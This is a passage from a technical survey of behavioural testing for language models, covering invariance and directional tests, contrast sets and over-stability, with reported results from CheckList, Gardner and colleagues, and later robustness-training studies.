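In in-context learning, a user describes a task, such as classification, in a large language model's prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, tested this with metamorphic relations modelled on CheckList. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash 50 chat messages to classify by sentiment and 50 yes/no questions that required some reasoning. They edited the inputs by hand, except for the typos, which a script produced by swapping neighbouring letters. They compared only the answers and used no probability tolerance.

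With no solved examples in the prompt, the failure rates for some of the edits that should leave the answer unchanged were, in per cent:

| Task | Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Synonym | 16 | 16 |
| Sentiment | Typo | 16 | 14 |
| Sentiment | Name in place of a pronoun | 14 | 10 |
| Sentiment | Added phrase about the past | 16 | 26 |
| Questions | Synonym | 24 | 26 |
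| Questions | Typo | 14 | 28 |
| Questions | Rewording | 14 | 18 |
| Questions with background text | Synonym | 6 | 8 |
| Questions with background text | Typo | 6 | 8 |
| Questions with background text | Rewording | 4 | 8 |

The models' answers were much more stable when the prompt included a text with relevant facts. Their accuracy on the unedited questions also rose, from around 80% to around 95%. A likely explanation is that the models switched between "yes" and "no" mainly when they had low confidence in either answer. Adding solved examples to the prompt had no consistent effect.

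Each percentage is imprecise because it is based on 50 items. A rate of 16% means 8 failures, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 29%. The table therefore can't show which of the two models is more robust.

Some of the failures are clearly errors. Gemini-2.0-Flash answered "yes" when asked whether the United States Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but "no" when "sclerosis" was misspelled as "scleorsis". GPT-4o said that an anchovy born in 2020 could not survive the 25th US census, but answered "yes" when the question was reworded to begin "Considering an anchovy born in 2020, can it".

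Other failures may occur because the edit changed the meaning of the input. Racharak and colleagues count it as a failure that GPT-4o answered "yes" when asked whether Orange County requires airplanes to be quiet but "no" when asked whether it requires them to be silent. A rule can require quiet planes without requiring silent ones, so both answers could be correct. They also object that GPT-4o classified "I'm really hungry" as neutral and "I'm really starving" as negative, but "starving" is a stronger word.

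The negation tests are even harder to interpret. Under the formal definition, the answer should reverse, but one of the examples changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing. The models did worst on these questions, with pass rates as low as 60%. If the other edits were like this example, it was reasonable for a model's answer to stay the same.

### Separating the edit from chance

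BERT gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so any change after an edit comes from the edit. A large language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an answer that changes after an edit might have changed anyway. In the sentiment test without solved examples, GPT-4o got between 45 and 47 of the 50 unedited messages right, depending on which kind of edit was being tested, presumably because its answers vary in this way.

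Running the unedited input twice gives a baseline for how often the answers differ without any edit. One of the 36 relations that Cho and colleagues tested does this. Averaged over their three models and four tasks, the outputs did not match in 10% of cases. Inserting words gave a failure rate of 17% on the same tasks and nearly the same number of cases. This suggests that more than half of the failures after word insertion could have happened without it. The baseline may be lower for plain classification, since two of the four tasks had free-text answers and a program judged whether these were equivalent.

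Cho and colleagues also reran each of the 99,099 failed cases nine times. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which seems reasonable for the average over a large test. But more than a third of the cases failed in half of their runs or fewer, so a developer who wants to fix an individual failure should first check that it recurs. Since Cho and colleagues reran only the failures, the results don't show how many passing cases would fail on another run.

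Barr and colleagues note that equality is usually too strict a relation for programs whose output varies between runs. Testers can instead compare the outputs statistically. For example, they could run a language model 20 times each on x and x′. If the model answers "positive" 12 times for x and 11 times for x′, there is little evidence that the edit had an effect, even if a single pair of runs differed.

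*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports average failure rates of 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 70B and 21% for Hermes 2. These averages include chance variation and relations that required the output to change. Hermes 2 wrote many of the edits, which may have affected its result. Three people checked a sample of the failures from all the models and judged 62% to be real faults. Bad edits were the most common cause of the rest. The tests are therefore better for finding cases to inspect than for measuring how often users will get an unstable answer. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents the software from this work as a tool others can use on unlabelled text, with built-in prompts for language inference, sentiment and two other tasks.

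### Which edits suit an invariance test?

An edit suits an invariance test if it changes only features that are irrelevant to the task. The clearest cases follow from the task's definition. If question A is a duplicate of question B, then B is a duplicate of A, so the order in which a model receives them can't affect the correct answer. Ribeiro and colleagues found that reversing the order changed BERT's prediction in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2%. These rates are lower than those for typos, but the failures are hard to dispute. The test resembles Chen and colleagues' reversed-route test, in which the two distances must be equal as long as every link works in both directions.

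For most edits to language, whether the prediction should stay the same is a judgement about the task. Capital letters shouldn't affect the answer to a factual question, and Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes an invariance relation for this. But it also includes a relation for sentiment in which capitalising the nouns and adjectives should make the sentiment stronger, since people use capitals for emphasis.

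Whether a prediction should stay the same also depends on the form of the output. Changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" should leave the label "positive" unchanged, but a model that rates sentiment on a numerical scale might reasonably give the second sentence a higher score. The tester could then keep the edit and check only that both scores are positive.

An edit can also change the text too much for an invariance test. One swapped letter usually leaves a word readable, but the software that Cho and colleagues used to misspell "What is the capital of Chile?" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might well not recognise. A changed answer to that question is weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary typos. A small typo can also produce a different word, as when "I'm so tired" becomes "I'm so tried".

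The tester should change only one part of the input at a time. Cho and colleagues edited the text but kept the instructions in the prompt fixed, because changing the instructions could affect the answer for a different reason. Names also need care. A person's name can suggest gender or ethnicity, and a place name that is irrelevant to the sentiment of a tweet may determine the answer to a question. If "Chile" becomes "Peru" in the question about the capital, a model that still answers "Santiago" is wrong.

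## When should a prediction change, and how is that tested?

When an edit changes the correct answer, as in the question about Chile's capital, the model's answer should change too. A directional test checks for this. It follows the same steps as an invariance test, except that the test writer states how the edit should affect the output.

### Four kinds of expectation

Directional tests differ in strictness. In this table, f(x) is the label a model predicts for an input x, s(x) is a numerical score, such as the probability of "positive", and y′ is the label the test writer expects after the edit.

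| Expectation | The model passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output must not move the wrong way | s(x′) ≤ s(x) + 0.1 | A tweet gains the sentence "You are lame." |
| The output must differ | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | "Pacific" becomes "Atlantic" in the hypothesis about the boat |
| The output must move in a stated direction | s(x′) > s(x) | "The food was good" becomes "The food was really good" |
| The output must reach a given label | f(x′) = y′ | "England" becomes "Turkey" in one of two duplicate questions |

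When an edit may have no effect, a suitable test requires only that the prediction not move in the wrong direction. Ribeiro and colleagues added insults to airline tweets, some of which already contained complaints like "your service sucks". Another insult can barely lower the sentiment score of such a tweet, so they required only that the score not rise by more than 0.1. The drawback is that a model can pass even if the added sentence has no effect on its predictions.

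Requiring only that the prediction change suits the boat example, where the old label is clearly wrong after the edit but the new one is disputed. However, a model also passes if it changes to a wrong label. If a task has only two labels and the edit reverses the correct one, a model that is wrong both before and after the edit passes too.

A directional test specifies which way a prediction should move, so a move in the opposite direction counts as a failure. The catalogue that Cho and colleagues compiled includes several such rules for sentiment. For example, adding an emphasising adverb or replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should make the sentiment stronger. These tests need a score for sentiment strength, because the label may correctly be "positive" both before and after the edit.

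The strictest tests specify the label the model should predict after the edit. Sometimes the test writer can set this label without knowing the old one. For example, two questions about the populations of different countries are not duplicates, whatever the model answered before the edit. In other cases, the expected label follows from the model's first answer. If a model identifies Ann as Ben's parent, it should answer "child" when asked how Ben is related to Ann.

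### Added praise and added insults

CheckList's two directional tests for sentiment use the weakest kind of expectation. The failure rates from November 2019, in per cent, were:

| Added text | Fails if the score | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, such as "You are extraordinary." | falls by more than 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| An insult, such as "You are lame." | rises by more than 0.1 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

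Google's score became clearly more positive for over a third of the tweets when an insult was added to the end. Vocabulary may have been part of the problem, because the service also misclassified 15.0% of short sentences such as "I despised that aircraft." RoBERTa misclassified only 0.2% of those sentences, so vocabulary can't explain its failures. It usually classified such words correctly in short sentences, but its score sometimes became more positive when they followed a tweet.

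Ribeiro and colleagues also ran directional tests on duplicate-question detection, where they could name the expected label. In one test, they paired questions with paraphrases, such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?" BERT failed to label 69.0% of these pairs as duplicates, and RoBERTa failed on 25.0%.

In another test, they kept a question's first word and its names but had RoBERTa fill in the rest. For example, they paired a question about getting a US visa if Donald Trump was elected with "Will the US accept Donald Trump?" Both models still answered "duplicate" in about 30% of cases, although a few of the generated questions may have been duplicates. The two tests complement each other, because a model that always answers "duplicate" passes the first and fails the second.

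### Contrast sets

A directional test usually applies one rule to many texts. Gardner and colleagues instead had experts edit test items one at a time, in small ways that typically change the gold label. A contrast set consists of the original item and its edited versions.

Contrast sets can be explained with a map where every possible input is a point coloured by its correct label. The decision boundary runs where the colours meet. If a dataset has systematic gaps, a straight line may separate all its test points even though the true boundary winds between them. More points from the same source will have the same gaps. A contrast set instead samples the area around one test item, called the pivot.

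Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around a pivot x as the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is the largest distance allowed. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually with labels that differ from the pivot's. In practice, the experts judge what counts as a small edit.

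One pivot comes from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether a sentence about two photos is true. Its sentence correctly says that two chow dogs, similar in colour and pose, are facing each other in one image. The sentence becomes false if "dogs" is changed to "cats", "Two" to "Three" or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". The experts could also replace a photo. A model that relies on a cue in the unchanged part of the sentence will give the same answer before and after a word is changed, so one of its answers will be wrong.

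Some edits in a contrast set leave the label unchanged. MATRES, a dataset about the order of events, has a sentence in which Colonel Collins "followed" a normal progression "once" she was "picked" as an astronaut. Moving the "once" clause to the front doesn't affect which event came first, but replacing "once" with "before" does. A single set can therefore test whether a model changes its answer when it should and keeps it otherwise.

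### Accuracy and contrast consistency

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. It can differ greatly from accuracy. Suppose there are ten sets of four items and a model makes four errors. Its accuracy is 36/40 = 90%. If the errors fall in four different sets, only six sets are free of errors and consistency is 60%. If all four errors fall in the same set, consistency is also 90%.

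This measure penalizes reliance on shortcuts. If a two-label task has one original and one edited item per set, and every edit reverses the label, a model that gives both items the same answer has 50% accuracy but 0% consistency.

Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. If a model is right on 90% of items and its errors are independent, its expected consistency is 0.9² = 81% for sets of two and 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% for sets of four. Comparing consistency between datasets with different set sizes can therefore be misleading.

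Some other work uses "consistency" to mean only agreement. For example, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on variants of the same question, and gives a set of answers the top consistency score if they all agree, even if they are all wrong.

### Who writes the edits, and what they cost

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's own creators write the contrast sets, because they know best which abilities the dataset should test. The creators list the relevant phenomena, then edit items from the test set accordingly. Ideally, they release the contrast sets with the dataset, before existing models can influence the choice of edits. This was no longer possible for the ten datasets in Gardner and colleagues' own study.

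The experts also shouldn't look at a model's answers while they write. Editing until a model fails produces adversarial examples, which have the opposite aim of changing the model's prediction while keeping the gold label the same. Gardner and colleagues do accept trying a model on a handful of early edits to see which phenomena are worth the effort.

For most of the ten datasets, each edit took 1–3 minutes, or about 17–50 hours for 1,000 edits. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking edits to 588 film reviews, or roughly 7 minutes per review. Edits for dependency parsing, which means working out which words in a sentence depend on which others, took 10–15 minutes each. The parsing set has only 150 edits, and 1,000 would take up to 250 hours.

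### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues tested one strong model of the time on each dataset. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | not tested |
| IMDb | Classify the sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
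| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | not tested |
| UD English | Attach phrases in dependency parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | not tested |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested |
| Quoref | Answer questions that need coreference | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
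| ROPES | Apply a described cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | not tested |
| MC-TACO | Judge answers about time and frequency | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | not tested |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the datasets use different measures. DROP and Quoref, for example, give partial credit for overlapping answers.

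Every model did worse on the edited items. The edits may have made the items harder or less clear, so team members who hadn't written them took the test on four datasets. On IMDb, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points, compared with 9.6 for BERT, so harder reviews can't explain most of BERT's drop. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so some of the model's drop may reflect harder questions.

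There is no such check for DROP, where the model's score fell by 25.7 points. Some edits made the questions harder by adding a reasoning step, but the model did best on these. In a sample of 100 edited questions, it scored 67.5 on those with an added step, 53.2 on those with a reversed meaning (such as "longest" for "shortest") and 47.3 on those with events in a new order. The low score on reordered events suggests that the model relied on a shortcut. The original questions usually mentioned events in the same order as the passage, so a model could often answer correctly without working out which came first.

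The parsing edits show a different kind of failure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase attaches to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". The percentages in the table correspond to 97 correct originals and 69 correct edits out of 150 pairs. Both were correct in only 26 pairs, so the parser got exactly one sentence right in 114. We would expect this from a parser that mostly ignores the words after "with", because choosing the same attachment for both sentences gets exactly one right. The same kind of parser had scored 95.7% on a standard test set.

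In BoolQ, by contrast, the errors were concentrated in a minority of the sets. Its 70 sets contain almost five edited questions each on average, so independent errors would have given a consistency of only about 17%, but it was 59.0%.

### What a pass can't prove

If a model fails a correctly labelled contrast set, its decision boundary is wrong somewhere near the pivot. A pass doesn't show that the boundary is right, since, as Gardner and colleagues point out, annotators can't label every input near a pivot. Adding an item to a set can turn a pass into a failure but not the reverse, so the measured consistency is an upper bound on how often a model would get the whole neighbourhood right.

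The same limit applies to CheckList. The commercial sentiment services always correctly classified simple sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

More cases of the same kind don't remove this limit. If a model passes 500 randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate on such cases is probably below about 0.6%. But if all 500 test negation with "not", the result doesn't measure how the model handles "hardly" or "I wish it was good".

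### Why label-changing edits are hard to automate

A program can add a typo or change a name without interpreting the text, but to turn a negative review into a positive one, it has to identify which changes are enough to reverse the label. Gardner and colleagues note that in most cases this requires a model that can already do the task.

One positive IMDb review called a film the greatest its writer had seen in 2002. To make the review negative, the annotator changed "greatest" to "most horrendous" and "rich" to "low budgeted", and removed praise from later sentences. A program that replaced only "greatest" would have produced a review with no clear label. For parsing, only a small fraction of the sentences could be suitably edited. For each of these, the annotator had to think of a new phrase that sounded natural, and also had to correct the grammatical analysis.

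Large language models can now write such edits, but someone still has to check them. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five open models edit texts to change their labels, using two prompting methods. Ninety people then labelled samples of the edited texts. They judged that the label had changed in 62–87% of news items and 42–73% of film-review sentences, depending on the model and method. Larger models didn't reliably do better. For SNLI, the rate was 100% in all ten combinations of model and method. This is surprisingly high given that the annotators' overall agreement was only moderate, though an edit could succeed by producing either of SNLI's two other labels.

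Automatic checks of the edits worked poorly. Wang and colleagues compared the human results with those of 15 judge models, and even the best judge's estimate of the share of labels that had changed was off by about 23 percentage points on average. The judges mostly counted too few changes in the news items and SNLI and too many in the film reviews. A model's accuracy on the ordinary task did not predict how well it judged edits.

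A strict judge can still help filter out bad edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two language models to check edits that crowdworkers wrote to change the sentiment about food or service in a review. The judges rejected 84% of the edits that failed to change the label, and 94% of those they accepted were correct. But they rejected half of the correct edits, partly because of awkward wording or other changes in meaning. The filtered set therefore has fewer bad edits but is much smaller, and it may leave out some of the less obvious cases.

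### Later models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested whether larger models had solved these problems. They trained 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, to detect duplicate questions, and all had over 89% accuracy on the standard test set. Their overall accuracy was much lower on 53 CheckList tests, which included minimum functionality, invariance and directional tests, and fell to 51% for one small model. No model exceeded 95% accuracy on at least half of the tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on some tests accuracy dropped by 10 points from one size to the next.

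For contrast sets, Gupta and colleagues mainly used the model Flan-T5-11B. They left out NLVR2, which needs photos, and added CondaQA, a set of questions about negation. The model had already been trained on the training data of every dataset they used except CondaQA. They gave it instructions and eight solved examples. Its consistency was far higher than the 2020 results on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO, but was high in absolute terms only on IMDb. On DROP and BoolQ, it scored higher on the original items without a comparable gain in consistency. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering didn't raise its consistency on any dataset. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, were less consistent on average.

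We can't tell from these results how well much larger models would do. Progress has been considerable on one older test that also requires a changed answer, the pronoun part of DiscEvalMT, which checks whether a system uses the preceding sentence to choose the right pronoun in a translation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* reports 97% accuracy for GPT-4o when it reasons first, compared with 72% for a system from 2018. The test had been public for years, though, so some of its items may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

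A test on programming problems gave worse results. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a coding practice website, and had Claude Sonnet 4 flip important words, such as "max" to "min", up to ten times in succession. Models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran these programs against the tests for the original problems. A program that still passed had presumably solved the original problem. The programs should have failed, but only 54% did. Keeping an output that should change is called over-stability.

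The function names may have contributed to this, because they often describe the original task and can contradict the edited instructions. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the names with a neutral one, about 66% of the programs failed the original tests. Versions of the models that reasoned before answering were no more likely to change their programs.

Even these figures may overstate the models' success, because the test only requires a difference. A program that solves neither the old task nor the new one also counts as a success. The models failed 8–15% of the problems before any edit, so some programs that appeared to follow the new instructions were probably wrong.

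## Can a model trained for stability miss changes that matter?

A model can be over-sensitive, changing its output when it should stay the same, but it can also be over-stable and miss changes that matter. The extreme case of over-stability is a constant classifier, such as a model that calls every tweet neutral, which is useless even though it passes every invariance test.

A classifier that always predicts the same label passes every invariance test, so these tests need to be paired with directional tests. Some directional tests are too weak for this purpose. The same classifier also passes CheckList's tests that add praise or insults to a text, but it fails any test that requires the label to change.

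A real model can end up close to a constant classifier, as Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, found when they trained BERT on CheckList's own tests. For the invariance tests, they minimised the loss

ℓ = −Σ p(k) · log p′(k)

where p(k) and p′(k) are the probabilities of label k before and after the edit, and the sum runs over all labels. A model that gives one label a probability of 1 whatever the input has a loss of 0, the lowest possible value.

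After further training on invariance and directional tests alone, a sentiment model that had already learned from film reviews labelled 95% of ordinary film-review sentences as negative, although only 47% were. On CheckList's minimum functionality tests, it labelled 0.3% of sentences as negative, although 43% were. The model had in effect learned one constant answer for film reviews and another for CheckList's sentences.

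The directional tests didn't prevent this because they only limited how the probabilities could change. In duplicate-question detection, where the directional tests specified the correct label, the same procedure did not produce a constant answer. The model labelled 59% of ordinary pairs as non-duplicates, close to the true share of 63%.

### Dialogue models

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested chatbots for both kinds of error. One task was to continue technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Their five Should-Not-Change strategies make edits that should not affect the reply, such as swapping neighbouring words. Two Should-Change strategies negate a verb or replace a word with its antonym. The antonym strategy, for example, changes "You need to install Ubuntu" to "You need to uninstall Ubuntu".

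Niu and Bansal scored each reply by how well its technical verbs matched those in the original human reply. After a Should-Change edit, the human reply is presumably no longer appropriate, so the score should fall. The scores out of 100 for one of their two models, VHRED, were:

| Edit to the conversation | Score should | Before training on such edits | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.94 | |
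| Swap neighbouring words | stay the same | 6.10 | 6.47 |
| Drop common words | stay the same | 5.49 | 6.23 |
| Replace words with paraphrases | stay the same | 5.38 | 6.39 |
| Paraphrase whole sentences | stay the same | 4.25 | 5.89 |
| Add grammar errors | stay the same | 5.60 | 5.93 |
| Add negation | fall | 6.06 | 5.01 |
| Replace a word with its antonym | fall | 5.85 | 5.43 |

Before the extra training, negation and antonyms had no significant effect on the score. Niu and Bansal conclude that the model ignored these changes in meaning, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The score was only about 6 out of 100, so the replies rarely matched the human ones to begin with. Negation also did change the replies. Their similarity in meaning to the original replies was 0.69 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.71 when neighbouring words were swapped. Reversing the meaning therefore seems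 to have affected the replies about as much as a harmless word swap did.

For the Should-Not-Change edits, Niu and Bansal trained the model to give the original reply to the edited message. For the Should-Change edits, they had to discourage that reply, so they added a penalty:

max(0, 0.1 + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

Here t is the original reply, s is the original message and a is the edited message. The penalty is zero once the original reply is at least e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 times as probable after the original message as after the edited one. The penalty makes the original reply less likely after the edited message, but it doesn't teach the model a better reply.

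The clearest case of over-stability came from another task, in which two bots each have a private list and must find the one entry their lists share. They can exchange messages or guess an entry, and each bot sees the other's guesses. The edits that had worked on the Ubuntu models had no effect on DynoNet, the best model for this task, so it looked very robust. Niu and Bansal then replaced every word in the messages with a random one, except for entities such as the names of schools and companies. The bots still completed 95% of the tasks, compared with 94% normally.

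DynoNet was robust to rewording because it used only the entities in a message. It didn't depend heavily on those either, since the bots still completed 82% of the tasks when the entities were randomised too, mainly by using each other's guesses.

### The argument from image classifiers

DynoNet learned to ignore words through ordinary training, which can also make image classifiers over-stable. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image into two groups of numbers, and the classifier uses only the first group. The researchers combined the first group from one image with the second group from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. The picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities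 for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first image.

They attribute this partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. Their alternative loss penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the label from the unused numbers.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that training for robustness can make over-stability worse. Such training usually sets a maximum edit size ε and rewards a model for giving the same label to x and to every x′ within that distance. If O(x) is the label that people would give, the argument runs as follows:

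1. The training assumes that no edit of size ε or less changes the true label.
2. Suppose this is false for some input x, so that there is an x₂ within distance ε of x with O(x₂) ≠ O(x).
3. A model that is constant over this distance has f(x₂) = f(x), so it must be wrong about either x or x₂.
4. The developer can reduce ε until it excludes x₂. But if some harmless edit x₁ is larger than the edit that produced x₂, the smaller ε excludes x₁ as well, and the model may be over-sensitive to it.

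No choice of ε can rule out both errors unless inputs with the same label are always closer to each other than to inputs with a different label. Such a distance measure would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone could use it to label a new input correctly by finding the closest labelled example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one example, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and over-stable models still labeled it "3". They also tested a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test images, it would keep the correct label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original label counted as correct under this guarantee after any such edit.

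A program edited 100 images within this limit. The model gave 96% of them their original label, but its labels matched people's judgements on only 63%. On 50 images that a researcher edited by hand, the model's labels matched people's judgements on 12%. The proof was valid, but it covered some edits that changed the digit.

Models without such a guarantee had the same problem. On edited images where people saw a new digit, an ordinary network's labels matched theirs 51% of the time, and those of five robust networks only 8–27%, although some of the five were designed for other kinds of edit. Over-stability also extended to larger edits than those used in training. A network trained on edits of up to 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on label-changing edits of 0.3 or more.

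### Does the argument carry over to text?

Both studies concern images, but the argument applies to any data with labels and a measure of distance. Text has the same problem if distance is the number of changed words. "The flight was good" is one word away from "The flight was bad" and further from "I enjoyed the flight", which has the same sentiment.

However, researchers who train text models for robustness often allow only edits from a list, such as synonym swaps. If every edit on the list preserves the label, step 2 doesn't apply, and a model can be stable under all of them without error. Such training therefore causes over-stability only if some listed edits change the label, or if the model also becomes stable under label-changing edits that aren't on the list.

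Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether a model trained for stability can miss changes that matter. They call an input a fickle adversarial example if a small edit changes the model's prediction but not the true label, and an obstinate one if the edit changes the true label but not the prediction. They used a program that replaced any number of words with synonyms to find fickle examples, and a single word with an antonym to find obstinate ones. In one obstinate example, BERT still classified two questions as duplicates after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

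They compared ordinary training with two existing methods that use synonyms. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms during training, and A2T trains on synonym edits chosen to fool the model. They also tested their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT). The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better:

| Task and model | Attack | Ordinary | A2T | SAFER | BAT |
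|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | Synonyms | 36.6 | 21.7 | 10.6 | 25.7 |
| MNLI, BERT | Antonym | 57.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 | 34.3 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Synonyms | 30.9 | 19.8 | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Antonym | 55.9 | 56.8 | 67.2 | 33.0 |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | Synonyms | 21.2 | 14.7 | 4.8 | 15.7 |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | Antonym | 44.9 | 36.3 | 50.1 | 16.2 |
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | Synonyms | 18.9 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
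| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | Antonym | 40.5 | 42.4 | 46.1 | 13.0 |

Training with SAFER made the models much more robust to synonyms but raised the success rate of antonym attacks by 5–11 percentage points. Accuracy on unedited items fell by at most 1.6 points, so a standard test would have missed most of the damage. A2T had no consistent effect on the success rate of antonym attacks, and in one case lowered it by almost 9 points. When attacks added or removed a negation, SAFER produced a trade-off on duplicate questions but no significant one on MNLI. The trade-off therefore depends on the training method, the task and the edit.

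SAFER's word list may be part of the cause. Its synonyms were words with similar vectors, which are computed from the contexts in which words occur. Opposites often occur in similar contexts, so some of the listed synonyms may have been antonyms. If so, training would have directly taught the models to ignore some changes in meaning.

The models were also over-stable after ordinary training. On MNLI, more than half of the antonym attacks succeeded, although in some of these cases the antonym didn't change the label.

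BAT trains on both kinds of edit, moving the model's internal representation of a sentence closer to that of its synonym version and away from that of its antonym version. Antonym attacks succeeded far less often than after ordinary training, but the models were less robust to synonym replacement than models trained with SAFER. Both training and testing used antonym replacement, so the results don't show whether the models would notice other changes in meaning.

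### Training on the tests themselves

The obvious way to fix a failure on a challenge set is to train on similar examples. Luz de Araujo and Roth's method, BELUGA, measures what a model learns from such training. They left one functionality at a time, such as the negation of positive statements, out of the training data and tested the model on it. They then did the same with whole classes of functionality, such as negation, and with whole types of test, such as invariance tests.

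The models did better on new cases of the functionalities they had trained on than on those left out of training. In sentiment analysis, the average scores (which combine the pass rate on the tests with accuracy on ordinary data) were 86.0 for unseen functionalities, 78.2 for unseen classes and 69.5 for unseen test types. Training on the tests still helped with most unseen functionalities in this task. In reading comprehension, none of the 24 combinations of training procedure and method gave a significant improvement on unseen classes.

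Training a model on one functionality can make it worse at a closely related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model trained only on pairs like the first may learn that the order of names never matters, which is another example of over-stability.

When the extra training used only test cases, performance on ordinary data averaged 67.5% across tasks and methods. Adding ordinary examples to the training raised the average to 88.0%. Even so, Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for now.

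Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, examined how training on one challenge set affects performance on others. Their model, a version of RoBERTa, had to decide whether a sentence followed from a table of facts. They gave it 500 extra training examples with one kind of edit and tested it on all five. In their examples, misspellings and paraphrases preserve the label, while changes to a negation, number or place reverse it. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

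| Extra training | Original test | Misspelling | Paraphrase | Negation | Number | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| Misspelling | 75.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Paraphrase | 73.6 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Number | 62.1 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 |
| Place | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
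| 500 examples of each | 72.6 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 |

Training on paraphrases lowered accuracy on negation by 6 points, as one would expect if the model had become over-stable. Training on misspellings lowered it by less, and with 1,000 test items per set, that smaller drop could be due to chance.

The losses were larger in the other direction. After training on changed numbers, the model lost about 10 points on misspellings, paraphrases and the original test. Changing a number often makes a true sentence false, so perhaps the model learned to answer "contradiction" too often. Training on all five kinds together avoided most of these losses. This combined training used five times as much data, but average accuracy on the five sets rose by almost 6 points even with 100 examples of each kind.

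### Consistency training of language models

Recent work trains large language models for stability directly. According to earlier studies cited in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), training a model to follow instructions raises its average performance but leaves it sensitive to the wording of prompts. In consistency training, developers reward a model for giving matching responses to related prompts.

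Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general objective for this, one version of which is to maximise

L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

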